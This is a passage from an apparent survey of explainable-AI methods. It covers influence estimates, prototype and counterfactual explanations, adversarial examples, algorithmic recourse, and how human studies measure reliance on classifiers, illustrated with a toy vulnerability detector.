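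The estimates have the right direction but are far too small. Removing (1, 0, 1) changes the label to "safe", but the estimate leaves it at "vulnerable". This example is extreme because it has only five cases for four parameters. The approximation is better when each case is a tiny part of the data and the model is simple.

The formula is also harder to apply to deep networks. H has a row and a column for every parameter, so with a million parameters it would have a trillion entries. Programs avoid building H by approximating the product H⁻¹∇L(z), but they still need the derivatives for every training case they rank. The formula assumes that training stopped at a minimum where the error rises in every direction. A deep network's error is usually flat in many directions, so H usually has no inverse. Programmers then add a constant to its diagonal, and the size of that constant affects the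 result.

Another problem is that if a network fits its training data perfectly, ∇L(z) is 0 for every training case, and so is every influence estimate. This happens to g after (1, 0, 1) is removed, because the retrained formula fits the other four cases exactly. Two training runs on the same data can also produce different deep networks, so the effect of removing a case can vary between runs even when the developer retrains. Influence scores can help a developer decide which training cases to check first, for instance for wrong labels, but the developer has to retrain to confirm that a case mattered.

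### Neighbours that make mistakes look right

When a classifier is wrong, its nearest neighbours can hide the mistake. If a network reads a badly written 4 as a 6, the most similar 6s in the training data are probably badly written too, and they make the label look reasonable. Ford and Keane's feature-guided neighbour selection instead shows cases that are typical of the predicted class:

1. Use LIME to find the image regions that repeatedly matter in 1,000 training images of each class.
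2. Keep the regions that also matter across the class as a whole according to SAGE, a relative of SHAP that scores features over a dataset, and drop near-duplicates.
3. Build a class prototype from the median value of each pixel.
4. Show the three training images of the predicted class that differ least from the prototype within those regions.

This ranking depends on the input only through its predicted class, so the chosen images are more like prototypes than nearest neighbours. In a sample of 100 test images, the chosen images were on average 6.87 from the input and 4.14 from the class prototype, while ordinary nearest neighbours were on average 4.92 from the input and 5.55 from the prototype.

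Ford and Keane recruited 98 English speakers and showed them handwritten digits in Kannada, a script from southern India. Each participant saw 36 digits, half of which the network had misclassified, and rated on a five-point scale whether the network's label was correct. One randomly chosen group saw ordinary nearest neighbours and the other saw feature-guided ones.

| Measure | Nearest neighbours | Feature-guided neighbours |
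|---|---|---|
| Rating of wrong labels (lower is better) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rating of correct labels (higher is better) | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Correct judgments | 65% | 70% |
| Time per digit | 15.7 seconds | 12.9 seconds |

The feature-guided group became more sceptical of wrong labels without losing confidence in correct ones. The two groups did not differ significantly in how helpful they found the explanations or how much they trusted the system, so asking users only for their opinions of the explanations would have missed this benefit.

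No group worked without exemplars, so the study does not show how much either kind helps compared with having none. The network was wrong on half the digits, far more often than a classifier in ordinary use, and the images were clean and centred. Still, for people who don't know the classes, typical cases seem to be a better check on a label than the closest cases.

### Whether people reason from cases

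Supporters often say that exemplars suit the way people think. Chen and colleagues compare ProtoPNet's procedure with the way ornithologists and doctors explain difficult identifications. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026) make the fullest case in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, drawing on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's theory that people classify an object by comparing it with a mental image of a typical member of the category. Doctors similarly carry "illness scripts", mental pictures of how a disease usually appears. Karolczak and Stefanowski conclude that a person can judge a prototype quickly and intuitively, and will analyse the decision carefully if the prototype doesn't match the case.

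This evidence is about how people classify things, and doesn't show whether they can tell what a classifier has done. Judging by resemblance is also known to cause errors, because people neglect how common each category is. A nearest neighbour that intuitively seems to match could therefore make a wrong label more convincing.

The argument also applies better to pictures than to tables. Karolczak and Stefanowski acknowledge that nobody can take in a row of 500 columns at a glance. They suggest showing a few related columns as a "prototypical part", but say that nobody has yet managed to extract such parts from tabular data. Long functions raise a similar problem, since a programmer has to read both before seeing what they share.

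*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) tested case-based explanations on nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar. The clinicians estimated foetal age from ultrasound images of the head, with 65 images at each of three stages. They first worked alone, then saw a model's estimates, and finally also saw its explanations, with at least a day between stages. The model was a modified ProtoPNet, and each explanation highlighted parts of training images that "looked like" parts of the new image.

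Clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimates, and to 14.3 when they also saw the explanations. The second drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.6). The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so most clinicians would have been more accurate if they had used its estimates unchanged.

Individual results varied widely around the average. With explanations, six clinicians improved, by up to 7.1 days, and four got worse, by up to 4.6 days. Nothing that Nicolson and colleagues had recorded beforehand, including age, experience and opinions about AI, predicted who would benefit. Clinicians who afterwards called the explanations helpful tended to have improved, but one who found it "interesting" to see how the model worked had the largest decline. Another could not understand why some examples came from completely different stages of pregnancy.

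Explanations also made the clinicians slightly but significantly more confident, and did not significantly change their trust. Nicolson and colleagues counted reliance as appropriate if a clinician moved towards a model estimate that was better than the clinician's own first estimate, or did not move towards one that was worse. This happened 65.8% of the time without explanations and 69.2% with them, but the difference was not significant.

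Part of the trouble may be that this comparison doesn't come naturally to sonographers, who normally take measurements such as head circumference and look them up on a growth chart. None had been trained to judge age by eye. All ten also saw the explanations last, so the study can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of practice. With so few participants, it also can't rule out a useful average benefit.

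Some of the study's results carry over to other classifiers better than others. The model sorted images into 13 age ranges, mostly about two weeks wide, so clinicians saw the same kind of explanation that a ProtoPNet for birds would give. But they were estimating an age, so they could move halfway towards the model's answer and be partly right. A programmer shown a "vulnerable" label can only accept or reject it, so the gains in days have no direct equivalent. Neighbouring age ranges also look alike, and Nicolson and colleagues let them share prototypes, which probably explains some of the puzzling examples. Classes with clear differences might cause less confusion. The finding most likely to transfer is that the same explanation can help one expert and mislead another.

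### Five levels of evaluation

Studies like this are rare. Le and colleagues examined 101 medical imaging papers in depth, chosen mainly for new prototype designs. Only 26 offered explanations in the form of image parts or whole cases. Four of these tested whether the explanations were faithful, and two tried them on people, one of them with just a medical student and a non-expert. The survey proposes five levels of evaluation:

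1. If the model also uses information that bypasses the prototypes, how much does the prediction change when the prototypes are switched off?
2. Does a prototype's similarity score fall when someone removes the highlighted region?
3. Does the prediction change when someone removes the prototype?
4. Do experts find the prototype medically meaningful?
5. Do clinicians make better decisions with the explanations than with the predictions alone?

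A prototype can pass one level and fail the next. It may respond to exactly the region shown but have almost no weight in the prediction. It may also drive the prediction faithfully but represent a hospital's text marker. No paper in the survey covered all five levels, and none covered both the second and the third. Only the study by Nicolson and colleagues covered the fifth level. It has no results from the lower levels, so we can't tell whether the clinicians struggled because the explanations were hard to use or because they were unfaithful.

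The levels also apply outside medicine. For a post hoc neighbour, though, the third level has to become a test of the training data, because removing the neighbour from the display can't change the classifier's output. The developer would have to retrain without that case, as with the linear formula g.

### Privacy

Most exemplars disclose part of somebody else's record, whereas feature scores describe the input the user already has. A bank that explains a refusal by showing the most similar refused applicant reveals that person's finances, and a hospital that shows a training X-ray reveals a patient's image. Removing names may not protect these people's privacy, since an unusual combination of details can identify a person.

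Allana and colleagues reviewed 57 articles on privacy and explanations published between 2019 and 2024. Attackers have used explanations to find out whether a person was in the training data, to infer sensitive attributes and to reconstruct the complete training set. These attacks work on several types of explanation, including feature attributions. Exemplars may make such inference unnecessary, because each neighbour shown is itself a piece of the training data, and anyone who can submit many inputs can collect them.

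If a vulnerability detector was trained on private software, showing a similar training example as an explanation could expose a company's source code. An example labelled "vulnerable" could also show an attacker a flaw that the company has not yet repaired. Developers can limit the exposure by showing only cases from public code, or a small fixed set of prototypes whose owners have agreed to their release. However, users may then not be allowed to see the closest or most influential case.

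## Counterfactual explanations

The nearest unlike neighbour has to be a recorded case, so it may differ from the input in many ways. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) avoided this in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* by computing a new input. In their example, a refused loan applicant learns that the income on file was £30,000 and that £45,000 would have been enough.

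A counterfactual explanation states what output the classifier would have returned if some of the input's features had specific different values and the rest had stayed the same. Ideally, no input closer to the original produces that output. Anyone who can run the classifier can check the stated output by running it on the altered input. For this reason, Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, call counterfactuals always truthful about the model, unlike explanations that approximate it. But this guarantee covers only the altered input, and people usually want to draw broader conclusions.

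### Searching for the closest change

To train a network, a program holds the examples fixed and adjusts the weights. Wachter and colleagues hold the weights fixed and adjust the input x′ to minimize

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

Here x is the original input, y′ is the desired output and d is a measure of distance. The first term penalizes outputs that differ from y′, the second penalizes changes to the input, and λ sets the balance between them. The program raises λ in steps until the output is close enough to y′.

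For the toy detector at (1, 1, 1), the desired output is 0. If the distance is the number of changed features, the candidates compare as follows:

| Candidate | Output | Distance | Value to minimize |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1), unchanged | 1 | 0 | λ |
| (0, 1, 1) or (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | λ + 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 |

When λ is below 1, changing nothing minimizes the objective. Above 1, the minimizer is (1, 1, 0), the same function without outside data. But a developer may be unable to keep outside data out, since the function may exist to handle user input. If the program keeps *e* fixed at 1, the minimizer is (0, 0, 1) once λ exceeds 2. The shortest counterfactual then changes both *a* and *b*, which tells the developer that repairing only one copy won't clear the flag.

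No program can list every candidate for a large network, so Wachter and colleagues search by following the gradient. In the toy example with *e* fixed, a search that started at (1, 1, 1) would never move, because saturation makes the derivatives for *a* and *b* 0 there. Wachter and colleagues start each run from random values and keep the best result. Runs that end at other points can supply alternative counterfactuals.

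### Few changes and possible values

The result depends heavily on d. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, their earlier grade average and their score on the LSAT, the law school entrance exam. They then asked what would have to be different for each student to receive an average prediction. For one student with a below-average prediction, the answers were:

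| Distance measure | Grade average | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| (Original values) | 2.7 | 18.3 |
| Squared differences | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Squared differences, scaled by each feature's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |
| Absolute differences, scaled by each feature's spread | 2.7 | 34.9 |

A grade average of 8.4 is about twice the usual maximum. The first measure produced it because it treats one point of grade average as equal to one point on the exam, although exam scores vary far more. Scaling fixes this, but the student still has to change two things. Squaring makes two changes of 1 cheaper than a single change of 2 (a cost of 2 against 4), so it favours small changes to many features. Absolute differences cost 2 either way, and the search tends to leave most features alone. Wachter and colleagues therefore recommend

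d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature k typically varies in the data.

The search can return an input that is close to the original but impossible. The dataset records race as 0 for white and 1 for black, but the search returned values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues solved this by running the search once with race fixed at each permitted value and keeping the result closer to the original. For both black students in their table, that result changed the student's race to white, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

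Combinations of values can also be impossible even if each value is allowed, as in Mothilal and colleagues' example of advice to get a higher degree and become younger. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier research which found that in some domains 30% of computed counterfactuals could lie outside the range of realistic data. Several later methods therefore use an autoencoder, a network trained to compress inputs and rebuild them. It rebuilds unfamiliar inputs badly, so the search can penalize candidates with a large rebuilding error.

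### Several options that a person can act on

The closest counterfactual may change something that the person can't, while a slightly more distant one would have been useful. DiCE, the method of Mothilal and colleagues, looks for several counterfactuals at once by minimizing

average output penalty + λ₁ × average distance from x − λ₂ × det(K).

K is a matrix of the similarities between counterfactuals, where the similarity of two counterfactuals is 1/(1 + distance). Its determinant, det(K), is 0 if two counterfactuals are identical and approaches 1 as the counterfactuals move apart. For two counterfactuals with similarity s, it is 1 − s². In the toy example, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) differ in all three features, so their distance is 3, s is 1/4 and the determinant is 15/16. The developer would see both ways to clear the flag.

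DiCE also changes the output penalty. If a lender approves scores above 0.5, a squared penalty still favours scores closer to 1, which leads to larger changes to the input than approval requires. DiCE's penalty falls to 0 once the score reaches about 0.73, safely past the threshold.

The distance to a counterfactual doesn't measure the effort needed to reach it. A new degree takes years however common degrees are in the data, but DiCE by default counts it as a single change, like any other change of category. Users can set feature weights, restrict features to a range or list the features that may change. Fixing *e* was a constraint of this last kind. The lender may not know which constraints apply, because only the applicant knows whether moving house or working longer hours is realistic.

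### Advice that outlives the classifier

A bank may retrain its classifier before an applicant has made the changes that a counterfactual explanation suggested. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) calls cases where those changes would no longer lead to approval "unfortunate counterfactual events".

The linear formula g, fitted to five functions in the previous section, shows how easily this can happen. It labels (1, 1, 0) safe, so a developer could clear the flag by cutting off outside data. If someone then retrains g without the training case (1, 1, 0), the new formula is a + b, which gives (1, 1, 0) a score of 2 and flags it, since the threshold is 1/2. The function with both copies repaired gets 0. Before the retraining, the repaired function looked riskier because its score was exactly at the threshold, while (1, 1, 0) scored only 1/4. A change that clears the current classifier's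 threshold by a comfortable margin can therefore still fail after retraining.

*Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) found that retraining on changed data could invalidate the advice of leading methods, and proved a trade-off between the effort a change requires and the risk that it stops working. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) therefore searches for changes that still work if the classifier shifts. *Verified Training for Counterfactual Explanation Robustness under Data Shift* (2024) trains the classifier and a counterfactual generator together, so that the counterfactuals provably remain valid under small shifts. These guarantees can't cover a lender that adopts a completely different policy.

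### Counterfactual images

An image has thousands of pixels, and a search can often switch the label by altering many of them slightly. The result satisfies the objective, but a person comparing the two images sees no difference. Researchers therefore restrict the search to images that a generative model can produce.

Revise, one of the methods that Delaney and colleagues describe, uses a variational autoencoder, which encodes an image as a short list of numbers z and has a decoder that turns such a list back into an image G(z). Revise adjusts z until the classifier gives G(z) the desired label, with a penalty for differences from the original image. Because the decoder redraws the whole image, unrelated details can change too. The search can also fail, as it did for 22% of handwritten digits in an earlier test.

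Many newer methods use diffusion models, which learn to turn noise into images by removing it a little at a time. *DocVCE* (2025) applies this approach to scanned documents:

1. Add noise to the original image.
2. Remove the noise in steps. At each step, use the classifier's gradient to move the image towards the desired class and the gradient of the distance to keep it near the original.
3. Refine the result patch by patch, and map where it differs from the original.

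The second step is difficult because ordinary classifiers are not trained on noisy images. *FiRe* (2026) describes a shortcut that estimates the clean image at each step and passes it to the classifier, but errors in the estimate can make the gradients unstable. Other work tries to keep the edits local. *MaskDiME* (2026), for example, builds masks from the classifier's gradients to confine the changes to the relevant regions. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko et al., 2026) builds named concepts into the generator, so that a user can switch one on or off while the image forms. On celebrity face photographs, this method changed the label at least as often as methods that need a separate classifier for noisy images, and distorted the pictures less.

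A generator also limits what the explanation can reveal. If a classifier relies on a faint camera artefact that the generator never produces, no counterfactual will show it. The user will see only natural-looking changes and may wrongly conclude that the classifier responds only to those.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier err. The same search can find both adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations, and Wachter and colleagues say that an adversarial change is essentially "a counterfactual by a different name". *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular counterfactual and adversarial methods are equivalent, and derives limits on how much their results can otherwise differ.

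*The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) argues that two properties still separate the two: how the new output relates to the true label, and how strictly the new input has to be close to the original. The toy detector illustrates the first property. If a developer stops outside data from reaching the function, the input becomes (1, 1, 0) and the label "safe" is correct. If an attacker instead disguises the source of the data, so that *e* reads 0 while outside data still arrive, the detector receives the same input and gives the same label, but the function is still vulnerable. Only the second case is an attack, which nobody could tell from the detector's input and output alone.

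Browne and Swift (2020) argue in *Semantics and explanation* that counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. They say the two differ in whether the change means something to a person, as a change in income does and a change to scattered pixels does not. In their view, researchers will need to work out what a deep network's inner layers represent before counterfactuals can explain the network satisfactorily.

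### Claims about the world and advice

When Wachter and colleagues write "If your income had been £45,000", they mean only that the classifier would give a different output if that one entry on the form were changed. A causal counterfactual, in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's sense, concerns what would have happened in the world, including everything else the change would have brought about. For example, a better-paid job might have meant a new employer and a new address, and the lender might take both into account.

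*Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) stresses that methods such as DiCE derive their counterfactuals from the trained model. If the model has learned a false connection, its counterfactuals will repeat it. Wachter and colleagues accept this, and compare it with a person who trusts somebody for being a Capricorn. It is true that the person would not have trusted them if they had a different star sign, even though star signs have nothing to do with honesty.

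They give two reasons for leaving out causal models. First, accurate ones are hard to build and to explain to the public. Second, people can use counterfactuals to check their records for mistakes, and a mistake in one field need not affect any other. The second reason is convincing for someone who wants to contest a decision, but it doesn't apply to someone who plans to earn more.

Algorithmic recourse is the study of this kind of planning. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (2026) defines its goal as finding minimal, actionable changes to an input that turn an unfavourable output into a favourable one. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* points out that researchers have used "recourse" and "counterfactual explanation" interchangeably. But for a counterfactual to serve as advice, the person must be able to make the change without causing unwanted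 changes in other features, and the classifier must still give the promised output when they reapply.

Wachter and colleagues wanted counterfactuals to help people understand decisions, contest them and learn how to get a different result. A single counterfactual may not do all three. For example, "if you were white" is useless as advice but gives strong grounds for a complaint. In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that EU data protection law contained no binding right to an explanation. The Court of Justice has since recognized one in CK's case, and the explanation it suggested is close to the counterfactuals they proposed.

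### Necessity and sufficiency

*Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Mahajan et al., 2020) uses the theory of causation to relate counterfactuals to feature attributions. A feature's value is necessary for an output if changing that value alone changes the output. It is sufficient if the output stays the same however the other features change. Few features of a real classifier are perfectly necessary or sufficient, so the paper measures the degree of each.

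For the toy detector at (1, 1, 1), we can count the cases:

| Values | Can changing only these clear the flag? | If these stay fixed, how often does the flag remain? |
|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1 | yes | 3 of 4 settings of *a* and *b* |
| *a* = 1 | no | 2 of 4 settings of *b* and *e* |
| *a* = 1 and *b* = 1 | yes, by changing both | 1 of 2 settings of *e* |
| *a* = 1 and *e* = 1 | yes, by changing *e* | 2 of 2 settings of *b* |

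Outside data are necessary for the flag but not sufficient. The missing first check alone is neither necessary nor sufficient, but it is sufficient together with outside data, and it would become necessary if the second check were in place. A closest counterfactual identifies a necessary set, which is {*e*} here, or {*a*, *b*} when *e* is fixed, but it gives no information about sufficiency. Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues argue that LIME and SHAP are closer to measuring sufficiency, so they and counterfactuals complement each other.

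They tested this on three datasets about income and credit. For 200 inputs from each dataset, they took the features that LIME and SHAP ranked in the top three. To measure necessity, they let a search change only one of these features and counted how many of the requested counterfactuals it found. To measure sufficiency, they kept that feature fixed and checked whether the search found fewer.

On the German credit data, which have 20 features, no top feature had a necessity above 50%, and many were below 30%. Holding a top feature fixed hardly affected the search for counterfactuals, so sufficiency was close to 0. By contrast, on a loan dataset that included the lender's existing grade for each loan, LIME ranked the grade first for 98% of inputs. Changing LIME's top feature was almost always enough to produce one counterfactual, but sufficiency was still below 20%.

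This result is partly due to how the test counts, since it asks for up to eight different counterfactuals and a yes/no feature has only one other value. It is also unsurprising that keeping one feature fixed doesn't keep the output the same while 19 others vary. The figures therefore don't show that LIME or SHAP computed anything wrongly, but they are good evidence against assuming that the top-ranked feature is the one to change.

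Features can also be ranked by how often each one changes across a set of counterfactuals. In a model of hospital admissions with more than 200 features, the top-ranked features were triage information with DiCE's counterfactuals, the patient's main complaint with LIME, and demographic features with SHAP.

### Choosing between equally close counterfactuals

The detector f′ = e × a × b flags a function only if both checks are missing. At (1, 1, 1), changing any one of the three inputs to 0 removes the flag. These three counterfactuals are equally close, so whoever provides the explanation has to choose among them, and may benefit from showing one rather than another. For example, a lender could show an applicant the counterfactual about income and leave out an equally close one about race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race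 was irrelevant to the decision.

Their remedy, like DiCE's, is to show several counterfactuals. This helps an applicant who needs at least one realistic option. It helps an auditor less, because the auditor can't tell from the list what the lender left out. Wachter and colleagues think large-scale statistics are likely to reveal systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions.

### Reading a rule into a single point

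*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes what a reasonable person might infer from one counterfactual. A bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $4,000 in an account, and suggests raising the balance to $14,000. She plans to save $5,000 a year for two years. She is assuming that a balance above $14,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold when she is 34. She may also suppose that similar applicants would get the same advice.

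The counterfactual doesn't imply any of this. A complex classifier might approve her at exactly $14,000 but refuse her at $15,000, or at age 34. Günther and colleagues proved that a counterfactual is uninformative about the classifier, in a precise sense, if it has no region of stability. This can be a region around the counterfactual in which every input gets the favourable output, or a region around the original input in which the same change works for everyone. If either region exists, the counterfactual is informative, but the region may be too small to be useful.

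Their proposal is an explanation card, which adds this information to the counterfactual. One example concerns an applicant without savings, whom a classifier trained on German credit data has refused. The card contains:

- the advice to open a savings account and put in 100 Deutschmarks
- the conditions under which the advice holds, namely savings above 100 marks and no checking account
- the features that make no difference, such as housing
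- a warning that a new job or more dependants could change the result
- a description of similar applicants who would get the same advice

A card for the toy detector could record that repairing both copies clears the flag, whether or not the data come from outside, but repairing only one does not.

The cards make the provider responsible for working out what people can validly conclude. Günther and colleagues suggest that the cards could help providers meet the EU AI Act's transparency duties for high-risk systems, which begin to apply in December 2027. But their loan example uses a decision tree, whose regions anyone can read off its branches, and stable regions are much harder to establish for a large network. They also leave it to future studies to test whether the cards reduce wrong conclusions.

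### Counterfactuals that people make

Most methods assume that people want the smallest change. Delaney and colleagues tested this by asking people to make counterfactuals. They trained a network to recognize handwritten digits and chose 50 of the 107 test images that it got wrong. Forty-two computer science students saw each image with the network's label and the correct one, then edited the image to help the network label it correctly. Half of the students were told to make the smallest changes they could.

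Delaney and colleagues compared the students' edited images with images from four computational methods, including Wachter and colleagues' method. The students changed the images significantly more than three of the methods did. Students told to make minimal changes edited less, but still more than those three methods. The fourth method, Revise, which redraws the image, changed about as much as the students did. The network's average confidence in the correct label was 0.94 for the students' images and between 0.33 and 0.66 for the computed ones.

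The students' digits also looked more like typical members of the correct class. In a pilot with drawings of objects and only five participants, people added rotor blades to correct a helicopter that the network had classified as a mushroom. The methods either changed a few pixels or found no answer.

Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactuals that resemble prototypes, but their study shows that people produce such images, which is weaker evidence. The students had to fix a picture, and the obvious way to fix a bad 5 is to draw a good one. They knew nothing about how the network worked, so their edits reflect what a 5 looks like to people. A minimal edit instead shows where the network's boundary between a 3 and a 5 lies. Someone debugging the network may need that information, but the edit is useless to a person who can't see the difference between the two images.

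### Ranges instead of single values

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, tested whether people do better with ranges than with single values. They recruited 236 people online to estimate Dutch house prices with the help of a model that used ten features. Each person was randomly assigned to receive no explanation, SHAP scores, a point counterfactual or an interval counterfactual. The point counterfactual described a similar house that the model would price €50,000 lower. The interval version gave a range for each feature, a tenth as wide as the feature's full range in the data. The study had three parts:

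1. In 20 trials, participants saw a house, the model's prediction and their explanation, and estimated the true price.
2. In another 20, they saw only the house, and estimated both the true price and the model's prediction.
3. In the last 30, they chose whether to let the model make the estimate or to make it themselves.

In the first part, the interval group's estimates were significantly more accurate than those of the group without explanations (p < 0.05). The improvements for point counterfactuals (p = 0.079) and SHAP scores (p = 0.163) were not significant. Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between the three types of explanation. They conclude that intervals are superior for understanding the model, but the data don't show that intervals are better than points.

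The first part is also an indirect test of understanding, because participants estimated the true price while they could see the model's answer. In the second part, participants predicted the model's output, which tested more directly whether they had learned how it behaves. No group did significantly better than another at this.

In the third part, when all ten features were visible, the interval group let the model decide significantly more often than the group without explanations (p < 0.01). The groups did not differ significantly when three features were hidden. Participants tended to make larger errors when they decided themselves, so relying more on the model probably helped here. Röber and colleagues used a single model of fixed accuracy, so it remains unknown whether intervals would also lead people to follow an inaccurate one.

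## How human studies measure whether an explanation helps

In Röber and colleagues' experiment, interval counterfactuals improved people's estimates of house prices but not their predictions of the model's output, so whether the intervals helped depends on which result counts as help. Researchers who study explanations commonly measure eight outcomes:

| Outcome | How researchers measure it |
|---|---|
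| Preference | People choose the better of two explanations |
| Satisfaction | People rate an explanation, for example for its detail |
| Felt understanding | People rate how well they understand the classifier |
| Simulatability | People predict the classifier's output on new inputs |
| Discovery of biases | People look for a flaw that the researchers already know about |
| Decision accuracy | People do a task with the classifier's help, and researchers count the correct answers |
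| Appropriate reliance | Researchers check whether people follow correct outputs and override wrong ones |
| Mental effort | People rate how demanding the task was |

Preference, satisfaction and felt understanding are opinions, and people can be wrong about whether an explanation helped them. Simulatability and the discovery of biases matter most to developers and auditors, who need to know how the classifier behaves. A doctor who uses a classifier to make diagnoses cares more about accuracy and reliance. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) separates these outcomes from properties of the explanation itself, such as faithfulness and compactness.

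### Following the classifier more often

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of reliance. Eight of them reported how often people agreed with the AI, which doesn't show whether they agreed in the right cases.

Suppose a programmer checks 100 functions with a detector that labels 80 correctly and 20 wrongly. There are only two labels, so overriding a wrong one always gives the correct answer. The table compares the label alone with three imaginary explanations:

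| Help | Correct labels followed | Wrong labels followed | Agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 64 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 72% | 76% |
| Explanation A | 68 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 80% | 76% |
| Explanation B | 66 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 82% | 70% |
| Explanation C | 68 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 72% | 84% |

Explanation A raises agreement but adds as many mistakes as correct answers. Explanation B raises agreement further but makes the programmer less accurate. Only Explanation C improves accuracy, and it leaves agreement unchanged. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that if a classifier is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, their accuracy can be anywhere from 33.3% to 100%.

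*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with a similar result. The type of explanation significantly affected how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03) but not their accuracy (p = 0.44).

Accuracy can also mislead. A programmer who accepted every label without judging any of the functions would score 80%, which is higher than the 76% in the first row. Schoeffer et al. (2023) point out in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy* that people can become more accurate by following an AI blindly, without getting any better at spotting its mistakes.

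Twenty of the 22 studies measured that ability by having people answer first, then showing them the AI's answer and letting them change their own. Researchers can then look only at cases where the two answers disagreed. Relative AI reliance is how often people switched to the AI's answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they kept their own answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong.

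Asking participants for their own answer before showing them the AI's may change how they behave. In earlier research by Green and Chen, people made the best decisions when they had to commit to an answer first. A study with this design may therefore underestimate overreliance in a workplace where the AI's label is on the screen from the start.

### Control groups and classifier errors

A study can test whether the classifier helps at all by including a group that works without AI, and whether the explanation adds anything by including a group that sees only the classifier's label. Comparing people's accuracy with the classifier's own is also useful, because if people using the classifier are less accurate than the classifier alone, their involvement has not improved accuracy.

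Studies of understanding need a different control, which shows people only inputs and the classifier's outputs, as in the Two4Two experiment described in the next section. People can learn a lot about a classifier from these alone, so if they do as well with the control as with an explanation, the explanation method has added nothing they could use.

The classifier also has to make mistakes during the study. If it is always right, participants can get a perfect score by always agreeing with it, and nobody can overrely on it. There have to be enough mistakes to analyse, but if they are much more common than in ordinary use, participants may trust the classifier less than they normally would.

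### Who takes part, and how many

Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed recruited laypeople or online workers, and nearly half used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. These studies' results may apply to a consumer app but are harder to apply to programmers who review code, because an expert may notice a bad explanation that a layperson would accept, or may ignore explanations altogether.

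Many studies also have too few people per group. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) calculated that its experiment needed about 53 people per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The Blackjack experiment with concept explanations had 13 per group. With groups this small, a non-significant result is weak evidence that an explanation doesn't work, and a significant result probably exaggerates the benefit because only large differences reach significance.

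Researchers can preregister a study, which means publishing the planned outcomes and comparisons before they collect data. Otherwise, readers can't tell how many analyses the researchers tried. If an explanation has no effect on any of eight independent outcomes, researchers who test each at the usual 5% level still have a 34% chance of at least one significant result (1 − 0.95⁸). Trying different subgroups or rules for excluding people can raise that chance further. An unplanned analysis can still suggest an idea, but researchers need a new sample to test it.

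### What people prefer

The largest preference study discussed here is *How Can I Explain This to You?* (Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues, 2020). The researchers showed 455 online workers a classifier's predictions, each with two explanations, and asked which explanation was better. They collected 4,970 choices. The six methods included Anchor, which gives if-then rules; Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM; and ExMatchina, which shows the training cases whose activations are most similar to the input's. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won. A dash means the researchers did not test the method on that kind of data.

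| Method | Images | Text | Audio | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExMatchina | 89.6 | 43.7 | 70.9 | 84.8 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8 | – | 48.1 | 42.0 |
| LIME | 47.7 | 70.4 | – | – |
| Saliency map | 39.4 | – | 46.1 | 40.4 |
| Anchor | 38.9 | 25.8 | – | – |
| SHAP | 33.7 | 59.9 | 34.7 | 32.8 |

Participants preferred explanations that showed similar training examples by a wide margin, except on text, where the nearest examples often seemed unrelated to the input. Jeyakumar and colleagues warn that the results show what appeals to non-experts, not which method is superior. Liao and colleagues object that participants had to pick the "better" explanation without knowing what the explanation was for.

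Preferences can be a misleading measure because people may dislike an explanation for revealing a flaw in the classifier. One reason people disliked heatmaps is that they can highlight parts of an image that people don't expect to matter, such as the sky in a photograph of an aeroplane. If the classifier does rely on the sky, the heatmap has revealed a serious flaw, but people rate it lower as a result. Showing them a similar aeroplane from the training data looks reassuring but reveals nothing about the classifier's use of the sky.

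### Predicting the AI and deciding with its help

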